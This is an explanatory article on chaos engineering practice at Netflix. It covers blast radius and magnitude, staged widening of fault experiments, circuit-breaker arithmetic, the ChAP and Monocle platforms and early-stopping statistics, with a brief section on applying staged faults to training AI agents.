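# Widening fault experiments in stages: chaos engineering practice and what it suggests for training AI agents

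## What is chaos engineering, and what does "blast radius" mean?

Chaos engineering means deliberately causing faults in a running computer system to learn whether the system withstands them. It developed at Netflix after the company began moving its software in 2008 from its own data centre to servers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Practitioners prefer to experiment in production, the live system that real customers use, so much of the skill is in keeping each fault small. An experiment's "blast radius" is the set of users, requests or machines it can affect.

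### One request, many services

Engineers usually split a large internet service into microservices, small programs that call one another over the network, each usually maintained by its own team. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) describes what happens after a customer logs in to Netflix, which had hundreds of microservices on thousands of machines at the time. The request for the home screen reaches Zuul, the system's entry point, and goes on to a service called API. API then calls Gallery, which produces the rows of titles for that customer ("Trending Now", "TV Dramas"), and waits for an answer.

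Gallery may respond late, return an error, or never respond. A timeout limits how long API waits, so that it treats the call as failed after, say, one second without a response. A retry repeats the call in case the failure was temporary. If the call still fails, API needs a fallback, a default response that it can give without Gallery, such as an older set of rows from a local cache or a set that is the same for everybody. A circuit breaker is software that tracks failures and stops calls to Gallery (the circuit "opens") once the failure rate passes a threshold. API then goes straight to the fallback, which gives Gallery a chance to recover. When all this works, the customer sees slightly stale rows and can still press play.

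Each of these devices is sensible alone, but combining them can cause failures. The same paper gives an example in which service A normally calls service B, which relies on service C. C becomes overloaded and returns errors to B. B's fallback has a bug, so B returns errors to A. A's fallback works as designed and calls C, which sends more traffic to the service that was already failing and causes an outage. Fallback code rarely runs in normal operation, which is one reason bugs survive in it. A 2014 study by Yuan and colleagues, which the Netflix engineers cite, attributed 92% of catastrophic failures in data-intensive distributed systems to faulty error handling.

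A longer chain comes from the introduction to chaos engineering that Netflix engineers wrote for O'Reilly in 2017. It is hypothetical, though they say that they based it on real events:

1. A customer opens the app while the phone has no signal and keeps pressing. The phone queues the requests and, once the signal returns, sends several hundred at the same moment.
2. They all land on one server of the profile service, because that service assigns each customer to a single server. The server cannot get answers from its database fast enough and switches to its cache.
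3. Answering from the cache is cheap, so the average load on the profile servers falls. A scaling rule that removes idle machines reads this as spare capacity and shuts the server down. Its customers move to the remaining servers.
4. During the move another service times out while waiting for the profile and uses its own fallback, a less personal page. The customer notices and reloads. Other customers soon do the same.
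5. The reloads push more servers onto their caches, the load falls further, the rule removes machines faster, and the growing storm of retries overwhelms the few that remain.

At the end, a service with no fallback for the profile service also fails, and the whole application stalls. The O'Reilly book calls every individual behaviour in the chain rational. That is a little generous, since the missing fallback is a defect, but steps 1 to 5 can happen without one.

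A large system has too many such chains for engineers to list and check in advance. Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016) point out in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* that the number of failure scenarios grows exponentially with the number of possible faults. A request that touches four services allows sixteen combinations of working and failed services. With a hundred services there are about 10^30 combinations, without counting the different ways each service can fail or the order in which failures happen.

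### The form of an experiment

Practitioners cause the fault deliberately and watch what happens. *IEEE Software* published the founding article, *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017), in May 2016. It works through a made-up example with Netflix's bookmark service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching.

Engineers begin by measuring the system's normal behaviour, called the steady state. At Netflix this is the number of video streams that customers start per second. The engineers then form a hypothesis, such as that losing the bookmark service will barely change that number because the fallback is to play the video from the beginning. To test it, they pick a small percentage of users and divide them into two groups. They make every request to the bookmark service fail for the experimental group and leave the control group alone. Later they compare video starts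 in the two groups. If the figures are about equal, the engineers have more reason to trust the fallback. If the experimental group has started fewer videos, they have found a weakness while disrupting only a few customers.

The experiment needs a control group because video starts rise towards the evening and fall at night, so a drop might come from the fault or from the time of day. Both groups run over the same period, so a difference between them that is too large for chance points to the fault. Netflix's engineers frame the hypothesis in terms of something customers would notice, because a busy processor inside one service may not harm anyone.

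The O'Reilly authors distinguish chaos engineering from testing, as does Casey Rosenthal, who built and ran Netflix's chaos engineering team, in *What Chaos Engineering Is and Isn't*. On their account, a test checks whether a property the engineer already has in mind holds (given this input, the program returns that output), while an experiment can teach the engineer something nobody had thought to check. The field has not settled the matter. Rosenthal and Jones (2020) acknowledge that the contributors to their book *Chaos Engineering*, who come from several companies, disagree about whether the practice is testing or experimentation.

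The distinction between tests and experiments is stronger as a claim about what the engineer must know beforehand than as a claim about logic, since "video starts will be equal in both groups" is also an assertion that is true or false. To write a test for the loop between A, B and C, she must already have thought of the loop, whereas to run an experiment she only has to make C return errors and check whether customers can still watch something. Once she has found the loop that way, she can write an ordinary test for it, as Rosenthal himself suggests.

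### From Chaos Monkey to written principles

Netflix was using chaos engineering tools years before it developed the theory. Its rented servers disappeared often enough to hurt the streaming service, so its engineers wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down production servers at random. It runs only in working hours, when people are available to repair the damage. In a blog post on its "Simian Army" of tools, Netflix (2011) compared this to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway every Sunday afternoon to practise changing it. The post also described Latency Monkey, which adds delays to calls between services, and Chaos Gorilla, which simulates the loss of an AWS availability zone (a subdivision of a region). Netflix acknowledged that much of the army was still an aspiration. Hochstein (2018), in *What I have learned doing chaos at Netflix*, recalls that only Chaos Monkey was in use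 when he joined the company, and that Latency Monkey was too dangerous.

On 24 December 2012, the AWS components that route traffic to servers failed in one region, and Netflix customers could not choose or start videos. Netflix responded with Chaos Kong, an exercise that simulates losing a whole region. AWS would not switch off a region that other companies were using, so Netflix's engineers redirected Netflix's traffic from that region to the others and watched what happened to video starts. By 2016 they were doing this once a month.

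That left a wide gap between one server and an entire region. Failure Injection Testing (FIT), which Netflix announced in October 2014, filled much of it by attaching the fault to individual requests. InfoQ's *Failure as a Service*, an interview with FIT's builder Kolton Andrus, explains that engineers could now aim a fault at one specific user or device. For example, Gallery can fail for a single test account and work for everyone else. FIT can inject only errors and delays, and only into requests that begin at a customer's device, so it cannot reach the calls that a service makes while starting up. The restriction to errors and delays matters less than it sounds, because most kinds of trouble look like one or the other to the calling service. The bookmark experiment, with its two groups of users, depends on this kind of targeting, and so does the automated platform that Netflix later built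 on FIT.

The written principles date from 2015. Rosenthal says that he took on the job of giving the team a charter early that year, and that about a month's work on "a manifesto of sorts" produced them. The 2016 article listed four:

- Build a hypothesis around steady-state behaviour.
- Vary real-world events. Past outages are an obvious place to look for them.
- Run experiments in production, since no test environment reproduces every aspect of the live system.
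- Automate experiments to run continuously. Netflix's engineers change the system hundreds of times a day, and a result from last month may no longer hold.

"Minimize blast radius" was added later, as a fifth principle. It appears in the 2017 O'Reilly text and in the current version of *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, the online statement of the principles, which dates from March 2019. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025), a review of 50 texts by practitioners and tool vendors, also treats containing the impact as a later addition to the original four. The 2016 article had already mentioned restricting a fault to some users to reduce risk, but only in a passage about choosing realistic events. The third principle makes the fifth hard to do without, because engineers who experiment on paying customers need to decide how many of them they are willing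 to inconvenience.

### Blast radius and magnitude

*How to train your engineers in Chaos Engineering*, a tutorial by Newman from the tool vendor Gremlin, distinguishes two measures of a fault's size, blast radius and magnitude. The blast radius is the part of the system that the fault reaches, for example 10% of customers. The magnitude is how strongly the fault affects that part. For example, taking up 90% of a machine's processor is a far stronger attack than taking up 10%.

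Suppose engineers delay API's calls to Gallery by 100 milliseconds for 1% of users. Raising the share to 10% widens the blast radius but keeps the magnitude the same. Going back to 1% and raising the delay to 2 seconds increases the magnitude at the original blast radius. The two changes strain different parts of the system. If Gallery normally answers quickly and the timeout is one second, the 100-millisecond delay will hardly ever trigger the fallback, however many users it affects, while the 2-second delay will trigger it on every delayed call. Widening the share means that API has more slow calls open at once, and a service that can handle a few of those may run out of memory or connections when there are many. Describing an experiment as small is therefore incomplete without both the share of users and the length of the delay.

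Not every paper separates scope from strength. *Observability and Chaos Engineering on System Calls for Containerized Applications in Docker* (2019), for instance, uses "blast radius" to mean the seriousness of an experiment's impact, which combines the two. The word "can" in the definition also matters, because the share that engineers enter into a tool is the intended blast radius, and the real one may be larger. According to the O'Reilly text, some Netflix experiments meant for a small percentage of users set off cascading failures and reached more people than intended.

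Practitioners usually advise starting with the narrowest scope that gives a signal and widening in stages, from a few test devices to all production traffic. If engineers already know that the system would not survive a given fault, they should fix that weakness before experimenting, because an experiment with a known outcome harms customers and teaches nobody anything. They should therefore expect the system to pass a chaos experiment, so that a failure reveals something they didn't know. The O'Reilly book treats "I'm pretty sure it will break" as a sign that the system is not yet ready for chaos engineering at all. It also requires monitoring good enough to show the system's current state, since without it engineers have no steady state to compare against.

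### Agents in training

Staged faults could also be used to train AI agents. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. To call a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a database query, and ordinary software runs it and returns the result. Tool calls go wrong in much the same ways as calls to Gallery, with errors, delays and stale answers. A rollout is one complete attempt by the agent at a training task. It is clean if it contains no injected faults and perturbed if it does. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes many rollouts, a scoring rule gives each one a reward (for example, 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise), and the training software adjusts the model to make the choices in well-rewarded rollouts more likely. A curriculum orders this training from easier to harder, which for tool faults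 could mean starting with rare, brief errors and ending with long outages. Unlike Gallery's code, which changes only when an engineer rewrites it, an agent in training changes in response to the rollouts themselves, including any injected faults.

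## How does an experiment grow from one test device to all production traffic?

In their 2017 O'Reilly text, Netflix's engineers describe four stages for widening an experiment. They begin with faults on a few client devices. Next, in a small-scale diffuse experiment, a small share of real users get the fault while their requests spread over all the servers as usual. In a small-scale concentrated experiment, the engineers send that share of users to a few dedicated servers instead. Finally, they inject the fault on a large scale, with no special routing. Diffuse and concentrated experiments can affect the same number of users and still expose different defects, because a concentrated experiment produces more failures on each server it uses.

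### A few devices, then a small share of users

Suppose engineers want to know what happens when a cache times out. The O'Reilly book suggests a dry run in a test environment, then a call to the production system from a test client, with the cache timing out only for that client. If the engineers own the device, the fault itself harms no customer. A device test can reveal a missing fallback, or an app that crashes when a row of titles comes back empty. But it covers only the devices and user journeys the engineers chose, and one device produces far too few failures to open a circuit breaker or exhaust a server's memory. Hochstein found Netflix's fault-injection tool FIT "great for testing with a single device" but noted that some problems appear only when many calls fail.

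The device tests should pass before any customer gets the fault. According to the O'Reilly text, engineers can skip these tests and start with a diffuse experiment if the tests do not cover the function in question.

Even a fault meant for one device carries some risk for other users, because the code that decides whether to inject it runs on everyone's requests. Hochstein shows an error log in which FIT hit a null pointer error while checking whether a failure applied to a request. He doesn't report any harm from the error. He advises testing the injection logic very thoroughly, especially when it sits in a library that every application shares.

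A diffuse experiment includes real customers, whose devices, viewing histories and habits vary. Customers in the sample may lose a feature or fail to start a video, but others should notice nothing. The experiment shows whether timeouts and fallbacks work for individual requests, which the system needs to survive brief, scattered errors. It does not normally reveal how a server handles many failures at once.

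The engineers also have to measure the affected users separately. If 1% of users get the fault and half of them cannot start a video, total video starts fall by only 0.5%, which normal evening variation would hide. Hochstein describes choosing the share of users as a balance between causing needless pain and injecting too little to tell whether there is a weakness.

Netflix's examples of a "small" share of traffic vary. In an example from the 2017 paper by Basiri and colleagues, the experimental and control groups each receive 0.15% of traffic. Slides from QCon New York show 0.5% for each group, and *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) uses 1% for each. Hochstein's example of large-scale injection with FIT is 10% of customer traffic.

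Even an experiment on production traffic can miss a failure that affects only a small group of customers. The 2019 paper gives the example of a problem on a single brand of smart TV. If that brand accounted for 0.1% of viewing, a total failure on it would reduce the experimental group's video starts by only 0.1%. The engineers could sample more of the brand's owners, but that would widen the blast radius for them, and Netflix was reluctant to do it. A device test on that television would find the defect at once, so device tests are worth keeping even after wider experiments have passed.

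### The same users on two servers

Whether a circuit opens depends on the failure rate at each server. According to Spring Cloud's *Circuit Breaker* documentation, Hystrix, Netflix's circuit-breaker library, opens a circuit by default when a server has made more than 20 calls to the failing service within a rolling ten-second window and more than 50% of them have failed. When Daniel Potter asked about these settings on the Hystrix mailing list (Potter, 2015, *Understanding metrics and circuit breaker configuration properties*), Matt Jacobs replied that the circuit stays closed below the minimum number of calls, whatever the error rate.

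The rest of the example comes from the 2019 paper. API, the service that assembles the customer's screen, runs on 180 servers. The engineers make its calls to the bookmark service fail for 1% of users. Suppose each server normally makes 100 of these calls per second, or 1,000 in the ten-second window, and calls without the injected fault succeed.

In a diffuse experiment, the chosen users' requests spread evenly across all 180 servers. About ten of the 1,000 calls on each server fail, which is 1%, so the circuit stays closed. Random clustering will not open it, because even on a quiet server with 21 calls in the window, eleven would have to come from the chosen 1% of users.

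For the concentrated version, Netflix's Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP) sets up a small copy of the API cluster. One percent of the cluster's 180 servers is 1.8, so the copy has two. Zuul, the entry point, marks every request from the chosen users with an instruction to use those two servers. These users generate 180 of the cluster's 18,000 calls per second, so each of the two servers handles 90 calls per second, or 900 in the window. All 900 fail, so the circuit opens.

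| Users with the fault | Servers they reach | Calls per server in 10 s | Failed calls per server | Failure rate | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, diffuse | 180 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | closed |
| 10%, diffuse | 180 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | closed |
| 1%, concentrated | 2 | 900 | 900 | 100% | open |
| 60%, diffuse | 180 | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | open on all 180 |

The figure of 100 calls per second is invented, but the failure rates do not depend on it. Hystrix's default threshold of 50% is also the default in another circuit-breaker library, according to Apache Camel's *Resilience4j Configuration*. The result does depend on the minimum number of calls. If each API server called the bookmark service only 15 times in ten seconds, routing the users to two servers would not open the circuit either.

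A small blast radius can therefore reproduce the local conditions of a large failure. Every bookmark call on the two servers fails, as it would if the bookmark service went down for all of Netflix, but only 1% of users are exposed. A diffuse experiment that exposed ten times as many users would not open a single circuit. The small experiment does not reproduce the effect on the rest of the system, though, because the fallbacks of two servers put far less load on it than the fallbacks of 180 would.

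The copy must also be large enough for its traffic. If ChAP sent the 1% of users to a single server, that server would carry 1.8 times its usual traffic, and the engineers could not easily separate the fault's effects from those of overload. ChAP also gives the control group its own two servers, so that the two groups differ in the fault but not in how their requests are routed.

### Slow calls and full thread pools

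Concentration matters at least as much for delays. According to the 2019 paper, Hystrix by default gives each protected call a pool of ten threads, each of which can wait for one response at a time. The average number of busy threads is the number of calls per second multiplied by the time each call takes. If the same server makes 100 calls per second and the bookmark service normally answers in 20 milliseconds, two threads are busy on average.

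Suppose the experiment now adds 900 milliseconds to the calls of 1% of users, and the timeout is long enough to let them finish. In the diffuse experiment, one call per second takes 920 milliseconds and the other 99 take 20. This keeps about three threads busy, well within the pool's capacity. On the two dedicated servers, all 90 calls per second are slow and would need about 83 threads. Ten threads can complete only about 11 such calls per second, so Hystrix rejects the rest and gives those users the fallback. Because rejections count as failures, the circuit also soon opens.

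In a real experiment of this kind, Basiri and colleagues injected about 900 milliseconds of delay. The thread pool filled up, and Hystrix then served only fallbacks for a period. The timeout was too long for the size of the pool and much longer than the service's usual response times, so the remedy was to shorten it. A diffuse experiment with the same delay and share of users would probably have missed the problem.

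According to the O'Reilly text, concentrated experiments should also reveal other hidden limits, such as lock contention, in which threads block one another while waiting for the same resource. If a bad fallback stops the dedicated servers altogether, according to the text, only the users in the experiment will suffer. That isn't guaranteed, because the dedicated servers still share databases and other services with the rest of Netflix, and a flood of retries could spread through those.

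A diffuse experiment can also test behavior that a concentrated one mostly skips. At 90 failures per second, a dedicated server collects enough failures to open the circuit in about a quarter of a second. After that, API goes straight to the fallback for most requests, and the experiment hardly tests the timeout on an individual call. This is a good reason to pass the diffuse stage first, as the O'Reilly authors advise. Netflix's own platform, ChAP, seems to have skipped that stage. The 2017 and 2019 papers on ChAP both describe experiments that go directly to dedicated servers.

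### All production traffic

Engineers should inject a fault on a large scale only after the system has passed the concentrated experiment, which, according to the O'Reilly text, "should provide a high level of confidence". They then remove the special routing. The effects now show up on the company's main dashboards, and customers outside the experimental group can suffer.

The last row of the table shows one way this happens. Engineers inject the fault for 60% of users, the failure rate on every server passes 50%, and all 180 circuits open. API then stops calling the bookmark service for the other 40% as well, so they get the fallback even though the engineers injected no fault into their requests. The blast radius is 100% instead of the 60% the engineers chose. Shared resources can have the same effect. If slow calls use up a server's memory, every request on that server is affected.

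A large-scale experiment can reveal defects that depend on total load, such as a cache that can serve 1% of customers but not all of them. The O'Reilly text states that nothing gives more certainty about a failure than subjecting every user to it. That certainty applies only to the injected fault and to the system as it stood that day, and a failure on a rare television model may still not show up in total video starts. If every user gets the fault, there is no control group, so the engineers have to compare video starts with another period, such as the same hour a week earlier.

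ChAP limits the experiments running at any one time to a combined 5% of traffic in each of Netflix's three regions, so the expansion from a few percent to all traffic happens outside this automated platform. Netflix's monthly Chaos Kong exercises work on that larger scale, moving the traffic of a whole region.

Not every experiment has to reach every user. O'Reilly's *Chaos Engineering* advises widening an experiment until it simulates, as accurately as possible, the biggest impact the engineers expect the system to handle.

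### The eight steps

The O'Reilly text places widening near the end of a procedure with eight steps:

1. Pick a hypothesis.
2. Choose the scope, as narrow as possible for the first run.
3. Choose the metrics, and decide what range of values counts as acceptable.
4. Notify the organisation.
5. Run the experiment, and be ready to stop it.
6. Analyse the results, and pass them to every team whose service is involved.
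7. Increase the scope.
8. Automate the experiment.

Step 7 only makes sense as a loop, although the steps are written as a straight list. Each time the scope widens, the team runs the experiment and analyzes the results again. It usually reviews the choice of metrics too, because an effect that was invisible in the company's totals at 1% may be plain at 50%.

Automation comes last because the first runs test the experiment as well as the system. According to the O'Reilly text, the aim is to establish that the experiment works correctly and that its blast radius is minimal. Healthy video starts prove neither. If a typo in the fault rule keeps it from matching any requests, video starts stay level and the system appears to have passed. ChAP's dashboard, described in the 2017 paper, helps by counting successful requests, successful fallbacks and failed fallbacks in both groups. A working fault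 should produce many fallbacks in the experimental group, so if the dashboard shows none, the fault probably never reached any requests.

A rule that matches too many requests is more dangerous than one that matches too few, and an automated schedule would repeat the mistake. So before the first run of a new kind of experiment, the engineers gather everyone with a stake in the outcome and warn CORE, the Netflix team that responds to outages. LaunchDarkly's *Testing in Production the Netflix Way*, the transcript of a talk by Netflix engineer Nora Jones, describes a less orderly process in the early days, when the team started a failure experiment, hoped it would go well and sat in a war room watching the graphs.

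After a successful manual run, the engineers automate the experiment because the system keeps changing. The O'Reilly text adds that Netflix's teams are under pressure to ship features, and that few would give up time to repeat experiments by hand.

### What the procedure leaves open

O'Reilly's *Chaos Engineering* states no condition that must hold before an experiment moves to the next stage. It tells engineers to increase the scope after gaining "some confidence" from smaller experiments, and to automate after they have "successfully conducted" the experiment. It does not specify how many passes are enough, how long each run should last, or who decides. This is surprising because the book compares chaos engineering to clinical trials, where researchers normally fix the number of patients and the criteria for success before they begin.

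The number of passes matters most for weaknesses that appear only some of the time. Suppose a defect appears in one run out of ten, perhaps because it needs an unusual mix of traffic. The system then has a 90% chance of passing a single run and a 59% chance of passing five in a row. It takes 29 runs for the chance of passing all of them to fall below 5%. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the system does not change between them, but Netflix's system did change.

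The authors also suggest no sizes between a concentrated experiment on 1% of users and a fault for everybody. They don't say whether a new version of the software cancels an older version's passes. Netflix's clearest gate applies after a failure. Jones says a failed experiment cannot run again until somebody marks the problem as resolved. She doesn't say whether the repaired system should then start again at a smaller scope.

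The four stages also cover only scope, with no schedule for raising the magnitude of a fault. Netflix's automation did not raise magnitude gradually either. According to the 2019 paper, it generated three types of experiment for each service call, which were outright failure, a delay just short of the timeout, and a delay long enough to exceed it. For any one call, it gave outright failure the highest priority. The two delays sit on either side of the timeout because the caller's behaviour changes there, and a series of smaller delays would mostly have confirmed that the caller can tolerate a slow response. Automatic adjustment of an experiment's size was still an ambition in 2017. The O'Reilly book describes it as part of an advanced programme, in which experiments would vary their own scope and impact to find the points at which the system's behaviour changes.

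## How does Netflix measure an experiment and decide to stop it?

ChAP, the platform that sets up dedicated servers for concentrated experiments, also measures the results and can end an experiment without waiting for a person. With early versions, the engineer who started an experiment had to watch a dashboard and judge whether customers were suffering, and in 2016 Basiri and colleagues still listed "detect divergence and stop early" as future work. By 2019 ChAP could measure results and stop experiments itself, using one test that follows video starts while the fault is active and another that compares the two groups in more detail afterwards.

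### One experiment from start to finish

In their 2019 paper, Basiri and colleagues follow the bookmark experiment through the platform. An engineer opens ChAP's web page and enters the fault (calls to the bookmark service fail) and the service to observe (API). The platform does the rest:

1. ChAP asks Spinnaker, Netflix's deployment system, for two small copies of the API cluster, each with two servers. Spinnaker copies API's current settings before the new servers start, so they run with the same configuration as the original. The copies register under new names. No other service calls those names yet, so the copies receive no traffic.
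2. ChAP starts a monitoring job on Mantis, a system that processes events as they arrive.
3. ChAP announces the experiment to Zuul, the entry point. The announcement contains the share of users, the fault, and the names of the original cluster and its two copies.
4. Zuul picks 1% of active users at random for the experimental group and another 1% for the control group. It labels their requests so that calls for API go to the right copy. Requests from the experimental group get a second label, which makes calls to the bookmark service fail.
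5. The labels travel with each request from service to service. When the experimental copy of API is about to call the bookmark service, the fault-injection code in its software library finds the second label and returns an error instead.
6. The Mantis job counts successful and failed video starts and downloads in each group, and sends the counts to ChAP once a second.
7. At the end ChAP withdraws the announcement, Zuul stops labelling requests, and Spinnaker removes the copies. A program called Kayenta then compares the measurements from the two groups.

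Netflix calls the experimental copy the "canary", a term from software releases, where engineers try a new version on a small share of traffic before everyone gets it. Unlike Netflix's ordinary canary releases, ChAP keeps each user in the same group throughout. In an ordinary release, the load balancer distributes requests one by one, so a customer whose request fails on the new version will probably reach an old server on the second try. Haley Tucker explains in *A Sticky Situation*, a 2021 talk about her work on ChAP, that this is better for the customer but can hide the error. In ChAP, users who retry get the same fault again, which makes the signal clearer but the experience worse. This is one reason the platform needs a quick way to stop an experiment.

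Keeping each user in one group also exposes faults that appear later in the same viewing session. Playing a video takes several linked calls, including one for the manifest (the data a device needs to play the stream) and one for the licence. A defect in the manifest may cause no trouble until the device asks for the licence.

ChAP counts video starts both at the servers and on the devices, because a server can return a response that looks valid but that the device can't use. The dashboard also graphs request rates, response times, errors and processor use for the two copies of API.

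### Why there are two tests

Netflix's main store of measurements, Atlas, is too slow for an emergency stop because its most recent reliable data are typically five minutes old. If each group normally started 20 videos per second (an invented figure) and the fault prevented all of those starts in the experimental group, customers would lose 6,000 video starts before a rule based on Atlas could react. Netflix uses the Mantis job to shorten that delay to a few seconds.

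Fresh data are still subject to chance. If each group normally has 20 starts per second and a fault stops half of those in the experimental group, the counts after ten seconds are about 200 in the control group and 100 in the experimental group, a gap that chance would almost never produce. If the fault stops a tenth of them, the counts are about 200 and 180, and chance often produces a gap that size. After three minutes they are about 3,600 and 3,240, and the gap is more than four times the usual random variation. A loss of 1% would not stand out reliably even after 45 minutes. A test that has to act within minutes can therefore catch only large harm, which is the kind the emergency stop is meant for.

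The slower test can use all the data and look at many more measurements. Kayenta runs standard statistical tests such as the Mann–Whitney U test, which pools the measurements from both groups, ranks them by size, and checks whether one group's values tend to rank higher than the other's. The QCon New York slides list four purposes for this analysis in ChAP:

- to check that the experiment itself worked;
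- to check that the live monitoring missed nothing;
- to find failures in a service that did not affect customers;
- to find out whether a service is close to an unhealthy state.

A normal count of video starts doesn't help with the last two. If API's servers survive the fault with hardly any spare capacity, customers notice nothing, but the owners still want to know.

Kayenta's tests control the rate of false alarms only if engineers run them once per experiment. Running them every minute and stopping at the first significant result would raise that rate. A single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of experiments where the fault has no effect. If engineers apply it ten times at equal intervals as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian,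 2022) reports that developers at Netflix were repeating Kayenta's tests during a canary release in the hope of finding problems early.

Their remedy is a sequential test, which keeps the probability of a false alarm below a chosen level however often the engineers look at the results. The test compares whole distributions, because an average can hide serious harm. The average wait after pressing play might stay the same while very long waits become more common, and customers with slow connections, who already wait longest, would suffer most.

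The method starts from a margin of error around each group's distribution. For a single look at n observations per group, the margin is ε = √(ln(4/α) / 2n), where α is the permitted false-alarm rate for the comparison. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 waits from each group, ε is about 0.047. The test detects a difference only if the share of customers who waited less than some number of seconds differs by more than 9.4 percentage points between the groups. With 100,000 waits from each, a difference of just under one point is enough. The sequential version uses a wider margin that holds at every moment of the experiment. Lindon and colleagues add a second stopping rule because a test of a harmless release might otherwise never finish. This rule ends the test once any remaining difference is too small to matter.

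*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) applies the same idea to counts of events such as errors and successful playbacks, the kind of data that the Mantis job produces. In the simplest case, the groups are equal in size. If the fault has no effect, each new video start is equally likely to come from either group at any hour of the day, so the test only has to detect when the split has moved too far from even. Both papers deal with software releases, but repeated looks cause the same problem in a chaos experiment, where there is much more reason to look often.

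### Safeguards

Basiri and colleagues describe four rules that limit the harm an experiment can do.

ChAP, like Chaos Monkey, runs only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., when engineers are likely to be at work. Netflix is even more cautious before the holidays and sets quiet periods in a calendar, although engineers can force an experiment to run during one.

The second is the automatic stop, which ends the experiment when ChAP's live counts show too much harm to customers. Hochstein says this takes under five minutes, and in one of Tucker's examples it took about two and a half. The engineer then gets a report of which measurement triggered the stop, with links to the logs, so she can find the cause without exposing customers to the fault again. Basiri and colleagues do not give the thresholds.

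Harm to the experimental group is one reason to abort an experiment. According to the QCon slides, ChAP should also stop an experiment if errors in the control group are too high, if the chaos code produces errors unrelated to the experiment, or if part of the platform crashes. A high error rate in the control group suggests that Netflix has some other problem, and the comparison can no longer isolate the fault's effect. If the monitoring crashed, customers would be exposed to a fault that nobody was measuring.

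Third, all concurrent experiments together can affect at most 5% of each region's traffic. Without this cap, twenty teams each running a 1% experiment could together disturb a fifth of all customers. The paper doesn't specify whether control groups count toward the cap. A region has room for two experiments like the bookmark one if they do, and five if they don't.

Finally, ChAP runs no experiments during a failover, when Netflix's engineers move traffic out of a troubled region into the other two. When a failover begins, ChAP stops experiments in progress and leaves waiting ones in the queue. One reason is that a failover invalidates ChAP's assumptions about each region's traffic. If the two remaining regions share the extra load equally, each receives 50% more requests than usual, and so does a pair of servers that ChAP sized for 1% of the normal traffic. Customers might then suffer from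 overload that looked like an effect of the fault. Tucker gave a second reason on Gremlin's podcast *Break Things on Purpose*. A failover means that something is already wrong, and the team does not want to add to it.

Anyone at Netflix can also press a button that stops every experiment at once. Tucker said the button is there so that people dealing with an outage do not have to debate whether an experiment caused it. Netflix has had to stop experiments manually when they spread too far, and O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius* reports that these emergency stops prevented "a much larger crisis".

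After an experiment passes, Netflix does not normally add more customers to it. Tucker told Gremlin that the team might run it for longer, in another region or at another time of day, because the mix of devices varies between regions. These repeats can reveal defects that the first sample happened to miss, but they do not show how the system behaves when many more users have the fault.

### How Monocle chooses experiments

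At first Netflix left service teams to design their own experiments, and few did. The chaos team worked closely with several promising teams, but Hochstein reports no rise in use afterwards. Jones describes meetings in which engineers tried to decide where to inject the fault, whether to use an error or a delay, and which measurements to compare. These decisions took a very long time, and she thought it was hard for anyone to keep all the relevant facts in mind.

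The team built Monocle, a companion service that collects data about each call a service makes and generates experiments from it. The data includes the call's timeout, number of retries, recent response times, and whether it has a fallback. This revealed defects before anyone injected a fault. For example, Monocle displayed a Hystrix command that would give up after 1,000 milliseconds, although the call inside it could take up to 4,000 with retries. The command could therefore abandon a call that might still have succeeded.

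Monocle generates ChAP's three types of experiment: outright failure, a delay just below the timeout, and a delay just above it. It calculates the delays from the service's settings. Suppose the timeout is 1,000 milliseconds and 99% of calls normally finish within 100. For the shorter delay, Monocle subtracts 100 from 1,000 and adds a 5% buffer, which gives 945 milliseconds if the buffer is 5% of the difference. A call that normally takes 20 milliseconds then takes 965, so it still succeeds but occupies a thread for nearly the whole timeout. The longer delay is the timeout plus 5%, or 1,050 milliseconds, so every call times out.

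There are many calls to test and three experiments for each, so Monocle has to decide what order to run them in. It first gives each call a criticality score, which is the product of four numbers. The right-hand column below gives an invented example where the API service calls the bookmark service through a Hystrix command for 8% of its incoming requests, with one retry.

| Factor | Value | Bookmark call |
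|---|---|---|
| Type of call | 1 for a plain network client, 100 for a Hystrix command | 100 |
| Incoming requests that trigger it | 0 if under 0.1%, 10 if under 1%, 100 if under 10%, otherwise 1,000 | 100 |
| Retries | 1 plus the number of retries | 2 |
| Links | Number of clients inside the command, or of commands around the client | 1 |

The criticality score is 100 × 100 × 2 × 1 = 20,000. Monocle multiplies this by 3 for an outright failure, 2 for the shorter delay and 1 for the longer one. The three experiments therefore score 60,000, 40,000 and 20,000, and the failure experiment runs first.

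The traffic bands affect an experiment's rank far more than the type of fault does. If 12% of requests triggered the bookmark call instead of 8%, the call's criticality score would be 200,000, and even its lowest-ranked experiment would rank above every experiment in the example. A call triggered by fewer than 0.1% of requests scores zero, and Monocle runs only experiments with a positive score. These numbers are rules of thumb, and Basiri and colleagues offer no evidence that using them finds more defects than another weighting would.

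Monocle then makes the score negative if the experiment looks unsafe. This excludes, among others:

- any experiment on a call that engineers have put on a blocklist, or for which Monocle has no recent data;
- outright failure of a call that has no working fallback;
- delays to a call that has no fallback and whose timeout also needs adjusting;
- any experiment on a call whose failure is known to affect video starts, downloads, logins or signups.

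Monocle looks for recent successes in production (within the last four days, according to Tucker) as evidence that a fallback works. If the fallback has been failing, the owners get a warning instead of an experiment, since the defect is already known.

The same reasoning supports the rule that a failed experiment cannot run again until a person has looked at it. The team's engineers were also working on a link that would record the harm as a known impact of that call and automatically exclude similar experiments. An experiment that has passed can run again only after a set number of days.

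According to the QCon slides, the automated runs found 14 vulnerabilities with no outages. The count is Netflix's own, and the slides don't give the number of experiments, so we can't calculate a rate of defects or accidents from it. In one case, ChAP added 376 milliseconds to the playback service's calls to the licence service, which had no fallback and a pool of only ten threads. The pool filled, calls timed out, and the circuit breaker opened. The team checked the fix in ChAP before releasing it, and after a day of real traffic the engineer responsible reported that every bad measurement for that call had improved drastically.

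### Noisy errors and rare devices

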